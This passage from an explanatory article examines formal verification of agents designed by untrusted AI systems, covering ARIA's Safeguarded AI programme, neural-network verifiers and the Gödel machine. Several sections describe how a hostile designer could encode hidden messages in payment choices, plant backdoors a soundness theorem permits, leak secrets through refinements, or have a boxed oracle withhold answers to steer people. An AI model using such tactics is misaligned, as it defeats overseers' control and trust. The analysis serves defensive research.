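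Hatfield-Dodds also considers neural networks far too large to verify. Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, stored as floating-point numbers, and computers round the result of each operation on them. A proof that assumed exact real arithmetic would not apply to the actual program.

Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree. They call the inner workings of language models too messy for easy verification, so they want to turn what networks have learned into ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues instead propose verifying the system's output without explaining the network itself.

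Hatfield-Dodds's objection about competition is harder to answer. He doubts that explicit software will ever outperform machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is strongest, so people who insist on verified code would lose to people who don't. He also doubts that society could stay safe by using AI only as a tool for writing verified software, because someone could turn the tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action to take next, carries out the answer and repeats.

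Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is regulation. If every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware had to block code that lacks a proof, nobody could gain an advantage by skipping the proof. Robots and other devices would also check each action, so the loop around the tool could do little. But this works only if the rule applies nearly everywhere, including to hardware that people already own. A single receiver can take the more modest step of putting an unverified network behind a proved filter. The filter preserves most of the network's abilities but slows it down and blocks some useful actions.

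The next table shows which properties each objection affects.

| Property | No formal rules for the physical world | Too little data | Networks too large | Uncompetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | only through hardware faults | no | no | hardly |
| Resource limits | only for time, energy and the like | hardly | no, if separate code enforces the limit | hardly |
| Isolation | through timing and other physical leaks | hardly | no, if separate code enforces it | yes, if the job needs the blocked information |
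| Action filter | if the filter has to predict effects | if the filter has to predict effects | no, if the filter is separate code | yes, when it refuses useful actions |
| Physical bounds | partly, though simple machines have good models | partly, though a few measurements may be enough | yes, unless a simpler controller can overrule the network | yes, because caution costs speed |
| Absence of harm | yes | yes | yes, unless each action has its own proof | yes |

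The objections are strongest against a proof that an agent is harmless, which is the property people most want. They have little force against a proof that an agent stays within its budget or uses only permitted tools. A receiver could demand these narrower proofs now, as long as it doesn't mistake them for a proof of harmlessness.

### Who writes the specification?

Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI to make sure it includes every desirable property. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide through collective deliberation which risks are acceptable. A single company that deploys an agent may accept risks that its neighbours would not.

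Ammann expects the specification to become the main thing people have to trust, because AI systems will do more and more of the proving. Her programme therefore funds work on tools that help people turn informal wishes into formal statements and point out unusual cases and hidden assumptions. It also studies how to combine the preferences of people who disagree about risk.

AI systems could write much longer specifications than people would have patience for, with separate rules for every tool an agent can use. But small differences in wording can matter a great deal. Suppose an AI system drafts this rule for the purchasing agent:

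```
if the agent pays x at step t, then x is in suppliers(t)
```

Here `suppliers(t)` is the list of approved suppliers at step t. If the agent is allowed to update the list, it can add any account and then pay it. The rule should have used `suppliers(0)`, the list from before the agent started, but a busy reader could easily miss the mistake.

No program can check a draft specification against the receiver's wishes, because those exist only informally until someone writes them down. The receiver therefore has to trust the AI that drafts the specification more than the AI that finds the proof. If one system does both jobs, it can leave a gap in the specification and then design an agent that exploits it.

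Using a different AI system for the draft makes this harder, though Philipp's experience with reviewers from a single model family suggests that the two systems could share blind spots. The receiver could also ask another system to design a harmful agent that satisfies the draft. Such an agent would reveal a gap, but there may still be a gap if the system fails to design one. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned the systems are.

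### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. David Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann directs it now. Its original aim was very close to guaranteed safe AI. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

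In 2025, nine teams began work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) covers two of the projects. One concerned AI that manages business processes. The other set out to write safety specifications for software agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Both would need models of the world outside the computer.

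ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a team to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper, but it dropped this plan in 2025 and put the money into tools for modelling and proof instead. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably not have selected any team, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon.

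ARIA then cancelled the next funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's overview page, *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people much less if anyone can get a similar model without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This also counts against Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, which depends on a worldwide standard for hardware.

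The new aim is easier to formalise. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and similar sites. A firewall is an action filter for network traffic, so its proof needs no model of the power grid. But ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and does not report that modelling the physical world failed. The dispute over world models therefore remains open, and Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among the later targets.

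In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), divides the work into eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify a component for six weeks, a separate team attacks it for one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results. ARIA pays for the attacks because the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may leave out real attacks, and the trusted computing base may contain false assumptions.

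The call also excludes attacks that trick people, exploit a wrong configuration, tamper with suppliers or measure physical side effects. ARIA estimates that the attacks still in scope account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

So far, the programme has mostly produced groundwork. One group of researchers is working on languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates, and intends to produce a single document about as long as a dissertation. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of these theory projects as closed and others as active. One of the application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, and built a library and mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA's account of that team's work mentions no agent with a proved guarantee.

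ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Under the call, the first projects were due to start on September 1, 2026, which would put the first week of attacks in mid-October. More teams can still join. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists October 31 as the next deadline for proposals and November 30 as the date applicants will hear the result.

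## What can the designer still choose once the theorem holds?

Most specifications allow many designs. A valid proof shows that the submitted design is one of them, but not why the designer picked it. The spending agent stays within its limit whether it buys what the receiver needs, buys nothing, or gives the whole budget to a company the designer wants to help. A designer with its own aims can therefore pursue them in every choice the theorem leaves open without invalidating the proof.

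### Counting the choices in bits

Suppose the agent makes 20 payments that together stay within the limit, and can send each one to any of 8 payees. That gives 8^20 = 2^60 possible sequences of payees, or about 1.15 quintillion. The theorem allows all of them because it concerns only the total. The choice among them can therefore convey up to 60 bits of information that the specification doesn't govern.

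Someone who sees the payments and knows the code could read those bits as a message. Five bits are enough for a letter of the alphabet, so 20 payments could spell out a 12-letter password. If the agent may also round each payment up by 0 to 99 cents, the cents can carry another 133 bits.

The receiver can reduce the number by adding rules. The table assumes that the receiver has already chosen which 20 items to buy and has every payee's price for each one.

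| Rule about payees | Patterns allowed | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| any of the 8 | 2^60 | 60 |
| one of the two cheapest for each item | 2^20 | 20 |
| the cheapest, or the first on the list if several are equally cheap | 1 | 0 |

The last rule gives the designer no say in who gets paid, but it also stops the agent from paying a little more for a reliable supplier.

The number of bits measures how much choice remains, not how dangerous that choice is. A single bit can do great harm if it determines whether the agent pays a swindler, while an honest agent may use all 60 bits to find good suppliers.

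The timing of the choice also matters, because a fixed pattern that the designer writes into the code can convey only what the designer knew at the time. If the agent works out the pattern while it runs, the pattern can convey things the agent has learned since, such as a customer's medical record.

### What a soundness theorem permits

The soundness theorem for Philipp's checkers guarantees only that if a checker accepts a certificate for a formula, the formula has no solution. Philipp points out two backdoors that this theorem would allow. The checker could reject valid certificates whenever the input contains a hidden trigger, because the theorem does not cover rejections. It could also copy its input to an extra output channel, because the theorem covers only the verdict.

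Philipp did not build these backdoors, but anyone can confirm the argument by reading the theorem. A related experiment also supports it. Philipp made 500 small random changes to verified code, 492 of which compiled. Of those, 96 still passed verification, and 32 of the 96 only made the program reject more inputs, which is the kind of misbehaviour the theorem permits.

Philipp accepts that a checker may reject correct certificates, since this reduces coverage but never compromises soundness. That is reasonable if the rejections are accidental. But if a receiver uses a checker from an untrusted designer to decide which agents to run, the designer could make it reject every proof about a competitor's agent.

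Philipp suggests demanding a completeness theorem as well. For a formula F and a certificate P, the two theorems would be:

```
soundness:     if check(F, P) = accept, then F has no solution
completeness:  if P is a valid certificate for F, then check(F, P) = accept
```

Completeness rules out the hidden trigger, but the designer can still choose whether the checker accepts an invalid P when F happens to have no solution. The receiver can remove this choice too by requiring the checker to accept exactly the valid certificates.

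Requiring completeness is less convenient because the receiver has to define validity precisely, and the checker may no longer give up on a huge certificate unless the theorem includes a size limit. Completeness also doesn't rule out the extra output channel, so the receiver needs a separate theorem that the program outputs nothing except its verdict.

### How a correct refinement can reveal a secret

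Recall the agent that orders black pens if a customer is ill and blue pens otherwise. If the specification allows either colour, its program is a correct refinement:

```
if customer_is_ill: order(black)
else:               order(blue)
```

Klein and colleagues use the same construction, with a program that sets one variable to 0 or 1 depending on another program's secret.

If no run of a specification overspends, no run of a program that refines it does either. Refinement therefore preserves any property that one can check by looking at single runs. But secrecy depends on how runs compare with each other:

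| Customer | Orders the specification allows | Order the program places |
|---|---|---|
| ill | black or blue | black |
| healthy | black or blue | blue |

Under the specification, a black order doesn't reveal whether the customer is ill, because both colours are possible either way. The program removes one possibility from each row, and the remaining ones reveal whether the customer is ill.

The seL4 developers solved this problem with a form of non-interference, a property that compares pairs of runs. They divide the system into partitions and require the following for every partition P, where s and t are states that may differ in data P must not learn:

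```
if s and t look the same to P,
and one step can lead from s to s' and from t to t',
then s' and t' look the same to P
```

The full version also requires the scheduler to be in the same state in s and t. The running partition's data must match as well if that partition may send information to P.

When s and t are the same state, the condition requires all possible results of a step to look the same to P. The pen specification fails because one state can lead to either a black or a blue order. This strictness is also why refinement preserves the property. Any two steps the program can take are steps the specification can take, so the condition already covers them.

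The seL4 specification did contain visible choices. In *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues report proving confidentiality for 98% of its functions in under 15 person-months. The rest were too abstract, because a free choice in the specification could stand for a secret in the code. The developers replaced these choices with abstract versions of what the code does. They kept the original specification for other proofs and redid the code's refinement proof for the new one.

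They also changed the scheduler, whose choice of partition could depend on what other partitions were doing. Partitions now take turns in a fixed order, each for a fixed time. If a partition has nothing to do, the processor idles until that partition's turn is over.

According to Klein and colleagues, the whole effort took 40.7 person-months. About 18.5 went into removing the choices and repairing the earlier proofs, 1.8 into the scheduler and 20.4 into the confidentiality proof. They estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years.

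The theorem also restricts how people may use the kernel. *seL4*, the paper on this proof, explains that device drivers can't receive interrupts and must poll their devices instead. The kernel also destroys an object when someone deletes the last capability to it, so a partition sharing an object could detect whether another partition still holds a capability to it. The theorem therefore assumes a setup that keeps a spare copy of the capability to each shared object where no partition can delete it.

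One weakness of a similar theorem for an agent is that it would compare runs of the same design, not one design with another. An agent whose code always pays the same 20 payees in the same order reveals no customer's secret, but the designer can use that order to encode a message.

Second, many jobs require the agent to reveal something. An agent that orders medicine has to tell the pharmacy which medicine the customer needs. The seL4 theorem can handle this with an intermediary called a downgrader, which receives the secret and selects what to pass on. But the receiver has to specify what the downgrader may release and prove that it releases nothing else.

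### Specifications with a unique answer

A receiver can leave the designer no choice of output if only one output is acceptable for each input. In sorting numbers, for example, the output must be in order and contain exactly the same numbers as the input, and only one list satisfies both conditions. The designer can still choose the algorithm, and therefore the running time.

A sorting specification can easily leave the order of equal items open. If a routine sorts suppliers' offers by price and ten offers have the same price, it can arrange those ten in 3,628,800 ways, so its choice of order can carry almost 22 bits of information. Requiring equally priced offers to keep their original order removes that choice.

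A full functional specification is therefore not enough by itself. seL4 had one, but that specification let the scheduler pick any ready thread.

Limiting the designer to one answer is harder when the receiver wants the designer to search for it. Suppose the agent has to spend exactly 200 on some of four items that cost 60, 80, 120 and 140. If we write 1 for each item it buys and 0 for each it doesn't, there are two solutions, 0110 (80 + 120) and 1001 (60 + 140), so the designer has one bit of choice. The receiver can remove that choice by asking for the solution that is smallest as a binary number, which is 0110.

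Checking that 0110 is a solution only requires confirming that 80 + 120 = 200, but checking that it is the smallest solution also requires ruling out the six smaller strings, from 0000 to 0101. With 100 items, there could be up to 2^100 strings to rule out, and nobody knows a method for problems like this one that is always much faster than an exponentially long search.

Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, study how an untrusted prover could help with this. They call the one acceptable solution canonical. In their protocols, the verifier asks the prover questions, partly at random. Even if the prover is malicious, the verifier will, with high probability, output either the canonical solution or nothing.

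Such protocols exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, including the shopping problem. But the general method requires many rounds of questions and a prover powerful enough to solve even harder problems. Goldwasser and colleagues found a protocol with a small, fixed number of rounds for one problem, matching up the points of two networks that have the same structure.

They also showed that such a short protocol is unlikely to exist for NP-complete problems, the hardest of this type, which include the shopping problem. If it did, a hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse to its third level, which complexity theorists generally don't expect. An ordinary check that a solution is valid takes only one message. So for hard problems, ensuring uniqueness requires much more work on both sides.

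The computational overhead is smaller for problems that computers can already solve efficiently. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) gives protocols in which the prover does a moderate amount of work and the verifier can confirm that a solution is canonical much faster than it could find a solution by the best known method.

### An oracle that can only answer or stay silent

One proposal from AI safety applies the same idea to everything an AI system outputs. People keep the system in a box and ask it only questions with a single correct answer. For example, they ask it to prove a theorem. A checker inside the box examines the proof, releases one bit that shows whether the proof is valid, and deletes the proof. The question already determines the answer, so the AI system can't choose its content.

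A single bit shows that a solution exists but not what it is. The receiver can find the solution by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. In the shopping problem, the first question is whether any solution starts with 0. It does, so the next is whether any starts with 00, and the answer is no. Two more questions, about 010 and 0110, complete the solution. The AI system supports a yes by showing the checker an example, but for a no it has to prove that there is none, which is again the hard part.

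The system can still refuse to answer, and the receiver can't tell whether it couldn't answer or chose not to. A system that plans ahead might withhold some answers to steer people towards other questions, and eventually towards a plan that suits its aims. If the receiver asks 60 questions and the system can leave any of them unanswered, there are again 2^60 possible patterns of answered and unanswered questions.

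The receiver can limit this by deciding on all 60 questions in advance and stopping at the first one that gets no answer. Then only 61 outcomes are possible, which carry less than 6 bits. If the receiver discards everything unless all 60 answers arrive, only one bit is left. But then the receiver loses every other answer if a single question really is too hard, and it can't use early answers to ask better questions later.

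The time an answer takes can also carry information. The receiver can prevent this by releasing every result at a fixed time and treating late answers as missing, but it must then always wait the full period.

This arrangement suits mathematics, and software or hardware with a complete specification, but it works badly for designing an agent. Suppose the receiver asks for the shortest program, with ties broken alphabetically, that has a proof of at most a million lines showing it never overspends. The question has only one correct answer, so the designer can't build its own aims into the program, but that answer is a very short program that never buys anything.

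A canonical answer is only as good as the requirements it has to meet. Even if the receiver adds requirements until the first acceptable program is useful, that program may still have dangers that nobody thought to exclude. A carefully hidden trap is unlikely because the designer did not put these dangers there on purpose, but accidental dangers can be just as harmful.

### Why an agent is not like a sorting routine

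People can define the right output of a sorting routine without knowing how to compute it, but nobody has such a definition for an agent that buys supplies. Two chairs may both be acceptable, and which is better depends on comfort, delivery time, the supplier's record and the buyer's taste. The receiver can't write down the result in advance, so it wants the agent to weigh these things.

The designer also has much more than 60 bits of choice if one counts designs instead of single runs. Suppose the agent learns before each of the 20 payments whether the order is urgent. It can then face 2,097,150 histories, and the designer can choose one of 8 payees for each, which comes to about 6.3 million bits. An outsider who watches one run sees only 60 of these bits, but the receiver would have to settle all 6.3 million to fix the agent's behaviour completely. A specification that did so case by case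 would itself be a design for the agent.

A formula can do the same job in less space. The receiver could give every possible purchase a score and require the agent to choose the highest, with a fixed rule for ties. The score then determines the purchase, leaving the designer no choice. If the score counts only price and delivery time, the agent has to buy a cheap chair that breaks within a week. If the designer helps write the score, its aims can still influence what the agent buys.

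A receiver can still fix the choices that matter most and leave others to the agent. For example, ordinary code could pick the cheapest approved supplier for each item the agent requests, so that the payees carry no information beyond the list of items. But the agent would still choose the items, and the receiver can't fix those too without doing the agent's job. With a catalogue of 1,000 items, a list of 20 purchases can carry 199 bits, more than three times as many as the payees could.

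## Can the proof cover a learned neural network?

An agent that has to balance comfort, delivery time and a buyer's taste will probably rely on a neural network. The program that runs a network is short. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats this layer by layer. A designer can easily prove that this program finishes and never writes outside its memory, because both are true whatever the weights are. But the weights determine what the agent buys, and they come from training, so the designer has no readable code for those decisions to reason about.

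### Bounding the output of a small network

To verify a network, the receiver chooses a set of inputs and states a property that the output must have for every one of them. Suppose a tiny network decides what the purchasing agent spends on paper. Its inputs are the expected demand `a` and the stock `b`, each between 0 and 100 boxes. If demand exceeds stock, the agent buys the difference at 1 euro a box. If stock exceeds demand, it pays 1 euro a box for storage:

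```
h1    = max(0, a - b)
h2    = max(0, b - a)
spend = h1 + h2
```

The values `h1` and `h2` are the network's hidden units. A ReLU is the function max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into 0. The receiver wants a proof that `spend` never exceeds 150.

The simplest method pushes ranges through the layers. Since `a - b` lies between −100 and 100, `h1` lies between 0 and 100, and so does `h2`. Their sum is therefore at most 200, which is true but doesn't prove the property. The calculation ignores the fact that `h1` and `h2` can't both be positive. Splitting the inputs into two cases fixes this:

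| Case | `h1` | `h2` | Bound on `spend` |
|---|---|---|---|
| no split | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 200 |
| `a >= b` | 0 to 100 | 0 | 100 |
| `a < b` | 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |

The two cases cover all inputs, so the agent never spends more than 100.

Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. If x lies between −100 and 100, max(0, x) is never above (x + 100)/2. Applied to both units, this gives:

```
spend <= (a - b + 100)/2 + (b - a + 100)/2 = 100
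```

Here `a` and `b` cancel out because the bounds are formulas that still contain the inputs. A zonotope is another way to keep track of such connections. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1.

These bounds are usually too loose in larger networks, so verifiers combine them with splitting. A unit needs no split if its input is never negative or never positive. Each remaining unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could need 2^300 cases, or about 10^90.

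### Why some safe networks have no short proof

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A benchmark that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* shows why the problem is so hard. It turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions, such as "p or r or not q". The network receives a number between 0 and 1 for each variable, and one hidden unit can test this condition:

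```
max(0, q - p - r)
```

If every variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), the unit outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 otherwise. Two more units for each variable x can compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. The network adds up the results for the conditions and, separately, the results for the variables. Both sums can be 0 at once only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also solve all these puzzles quickly, which no known method can do.

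This limits the proof requirement too. A designer can show that a network is unsafe by supplying one bad input, but showing that no bad input exists may take a very long proof. If NP differs from co-NP, as is widely conjectured, no proof system has reasonably short proofs for all safe networks. Making the designer find the proof doesn't help if the shortest one is too long to check. But this is a worst-case result, and a designer can look for a network that is easier to verify.

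### What the best verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for network verifiers. In 2026, its main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
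| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | the verdict stays the same throughout a region around a sentence |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | the advice to turn is acceptable throughout given ranges of five measurements |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the label stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | the label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change |

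The largest network accounted for only 18 tasks. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but in a 2023 talk Tegmark estimated that a large language model has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16 and 13 million times the size of the larger vision transformer.

Most of the image properties are also modest. They guarantee that a small change to one particular photo won't change its label, but not that the label is right. Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a dog", so the receiver can't ask for a proof that the network recognises dogs.

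Designers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One group of networks in the competition classifies small photos into ten categories. A network trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value labelled 83.5% of the photos correctly. For 66.0% of the photos, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN could prove that no such change would alter it. At 8/255, those figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

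When the verifiers report that a property holds, they don't have to supply a proof that a small checker could examine, which is another weakness for someone who receives an untrusted design. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, although the computer that runs the network rounds its results.

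AI has made verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second, settling 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors. But a verifier written by the designer's own AI system is an untrusted program, so the receiver would want a proof about it or a certificate with every answer.

### Language models

Small changes to a photo form a simple region, but a language model takes text as input, and the receiver usually cares about every text that someone might send. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. If a model knows 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens. A verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. The paper concludes that practical verification needs sets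 of inputs with a short formal description, such as all texts that fit a pattern.

Researchers can already certify some facts about the internal workings of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a text contributes to the model's next step. For instance, its method can certify that the parts with the most attention stay the same throughout a small region around one input. Such proofs may help people understand the model, but they don't limit what it writes.

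### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

General-purpose verifiers don't require an understanding of how a network does its job. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an understanding makes proofs shorter. Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned.

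They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks learned to pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and then to copy what they attended to. The theorem is a lower bound on accuracy over all 64^4 inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound:

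| Method | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding the bounds | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The second method relies on a mathematical property of attention. If the network is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on inputs that mix their numbers. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

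The third method loses much more because it takes the worst case for each part, even if those worst cases can't occur together. The first bound on the paper budget was too high for the same reason. The trick reduces this loss by moving the average effect of a shared input from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. It doubles the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

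Later work found short proofs for other small tasks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their method proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and ran three times as fast as trying all of the only 14,400 possible inputs. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful bound, which exposed gaps in those explanations.

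In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. They found that the ReLU layer approximates an integral by adding the areas of rectangles. This let them bound the layer's error from the weights without running it on all 3,481 input pairs.

People had to construct all these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the work with a crosscoder, a tool that represents the activity in many layers with one shared list of features. The method gave meaningful bounds within single layers of a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, but the bound for the whole model was too weak to show anything.

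The problem is that errors can build up from layer to layer. If a layer can magnify a difference by at most K, the proof has to assume:

```
error after this layer <= K * (error after previous layer) + new error
```

With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 in each layer, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, over 1,000 times the error of one layer. In the real network, most errors may cancel out. But Gross and colleagues suspect that this cancellation often has no short explanation, and without one the proof has to use the worst-case bound.

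Even a tight bound on accuracy may not be enough for the receiver. An accuracy of 95.3% on the number task allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, and a hostile designer may need only one. The receiver would have to demand a theorem about every input, or at least every input that could cause serious harm.

### Proving a guard instead of the network

The receiver can leave the network unverified and require a proof about a small guard. An action filter is the simplest example, because when it refuses a payment, nothing happens. A moving machine also needs a fallback controller, because refusing the network's command doesn't stop the machine.

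On a dry floor, the warehouse cart needs 6 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. Suppose a network drives it and can speed up by at most 2 metres per second squared. Ten times a second, the guard applies this rule:

```
if the cart could still stop in time after 0.1 s of full acceleration:
    let the network drive for 0.1 s
otherwise:
    brake until the cart stands still
```

At 4 metres per second, a tenth of a second of full acceleration moves the cart 0.41 metres and brings it to 4.2 metres per second. It then needs 6.51 metres to stop. The guard therefore takes over as soon as the obstacle is less than 6.92 metres away.

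The proof is by induction. The cart can stop in time at the start, and the guard allows only steps after which it still can. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the designer can retrain the network without redoing the proof. However, the guard sometimes brakes when the network would have slowed down by itself, so the cart will be slower in narrow aisles than a good driver would be.

If nobody can write a guard by hand, the designer can train one and verify it. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of such learned guards for control tasks with two to six measurements. The verifier must prove that every state the guard marks as safe obeys the safety rule, and that the system never moves from a safe state to an unsafe one. The proof has to cover all possible states, not just those near a few examples. However, the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the proof relies on a model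 of how the machine moves.

Guards for text are harder to specify. The sentence classifier in VNN-COMP is meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier receives only those numbers. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But another wording may fall outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers, so the proof doesn't show that the guard will recognise every way of asking the question.

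There also has to be a fallback. A cart can fall back on stopping, but an agent that has bought fresh food and not yet arranged delivery can't prevent waste by doing nothing.

### Checking effects against a request

A filter checks whether an action is allowed. Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, propose checking whether it is the action that somebody asked for. In their example, a possibly hostile AI system writes a driver, the code through which an operating system controls a disk. The driver can only propose commands. A small trusted program, the mediator, compares each proposal with the original request and carries it out only if they match:

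| | Request | Driver's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | write | write |
| First block on the disk | 100 | 200 |
| Number of blocks | 8 | 8 |
| Source of the data | buffer B | buffer B |
| Place in the queue | any free one | a free one |

Block 200 is a legal place to write, so an ordinary filter could let the driver overwrite whatever is there. The mediator rejects the command because it names block 200 instead of block 100. Each proposal also uses up a one-time token, so the driver can't carry out one request twice.

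The mediator guarantees that the disk receives only command sequences the specification allows. As with the cart's guard, nobody has to redo the proof when the AI system rewrites the driver. But the driver can still do nothing, choose the worst permitted option or leak information through timing. The mediator also can't catch errors in the specification. Hu and colleagues argue for this design but do not present a working system, so there are no measurements of its speed or reliability.

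They list six conditions that such a system has to meet. One is that each effect alone must be enough to identify the operation it belongs to. A purchasing agent's command "pay 40 euros to account 9" meets this condition, but a mouse click on a bank's website doesn't. The receiver would therefore have to give the agent a payment tool instead of a web browser, and the agent couldn't use shops without such a tool.

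The comparison also needs a precise request. An operating system specifies exactly which blocks to write, but a buyer who asks for a comfortable chair leaves most of the choices to the agent. For those choices, the mediator can check only whether the purchase is allowed, as a filter does.

### Replacing the network with code

The designer could also use a network to discover how to do a job and then submit ordinary code. Tegmark described a small example in the 2023 talk, in which he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers. An automatic tool then analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. They translated the program into Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those that never appeared in training.

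The theorem is as strong as any proof about handwritten code. It doesn't matter whether the tool extracted the network's algorithm correctly, because the receiver runs only the code. But addition has a complete specification and a short algorithm that people already know. AI systems have since become much better at proving code correct, but the hard step is still extracting an algorithm from a large network. One success with addition is very weak evidence that this will work for an agent.

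Tegmark expects most parameters of a large language model to store facts rather than algorithms. If so, the designer could move the facts into a database and prove theorems about the much smaller program that uses them. A proof could then show that the purchasing agent's program looks up each supplier's record correctly, but not that the records are true. A hostile designer could add false ones. Some of the network's skill, such as a feel for which chair a customer will like, might also consist of thousands of weak associations that nobody can turn into a short program or a list of facts.

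The designer can sometimes prove how much the simpler version loses. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Researchers approximated it with a simple linear formula in each region of its inputs, and the verifier has to prove that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of the formula:

```
formula(x) - margin <= network(x) <= formula(x) + margin
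```

If the margin is small, the receiver can run the formulas instead of the network and lose little performance. This is feasible because the network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for visual conditions. A language model's inputs can't be divided into a manageable number of regions.

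## What if the proposed agent itself acts on proofs?

A designer can also submit an agent that itself requires proofs, for example before it replaces part of its own code. An agent that rewrites itself is hard to judge because a proof about its current code may not apply after a rewrite. But if the agent accepts only changes that come with a proof, the receiver may be able to approve all later versions in advance.

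### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms about the hardware, the program's own initial code, the environment and the utility function. Utility might be, for instance, the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life. The search continues until it finds a new program and a proof of this statement:

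```
expected utility if the machine switches to the new program now
    > expected utility if it keeps running the old one
```

The machine then switches. The new program may replace all of the old software, including the proof search.

Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal". If the old program kept running, it would keep looking for other rewrites, so the second line of the inequality already includes the value of anything better it would find. The proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, but a better program could still exist that the old one would never have found.

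The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements. For example, if ZFC is consistent, it remains so when we add the false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. The machine's axioms, including those about the environment, also have to be true, or the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

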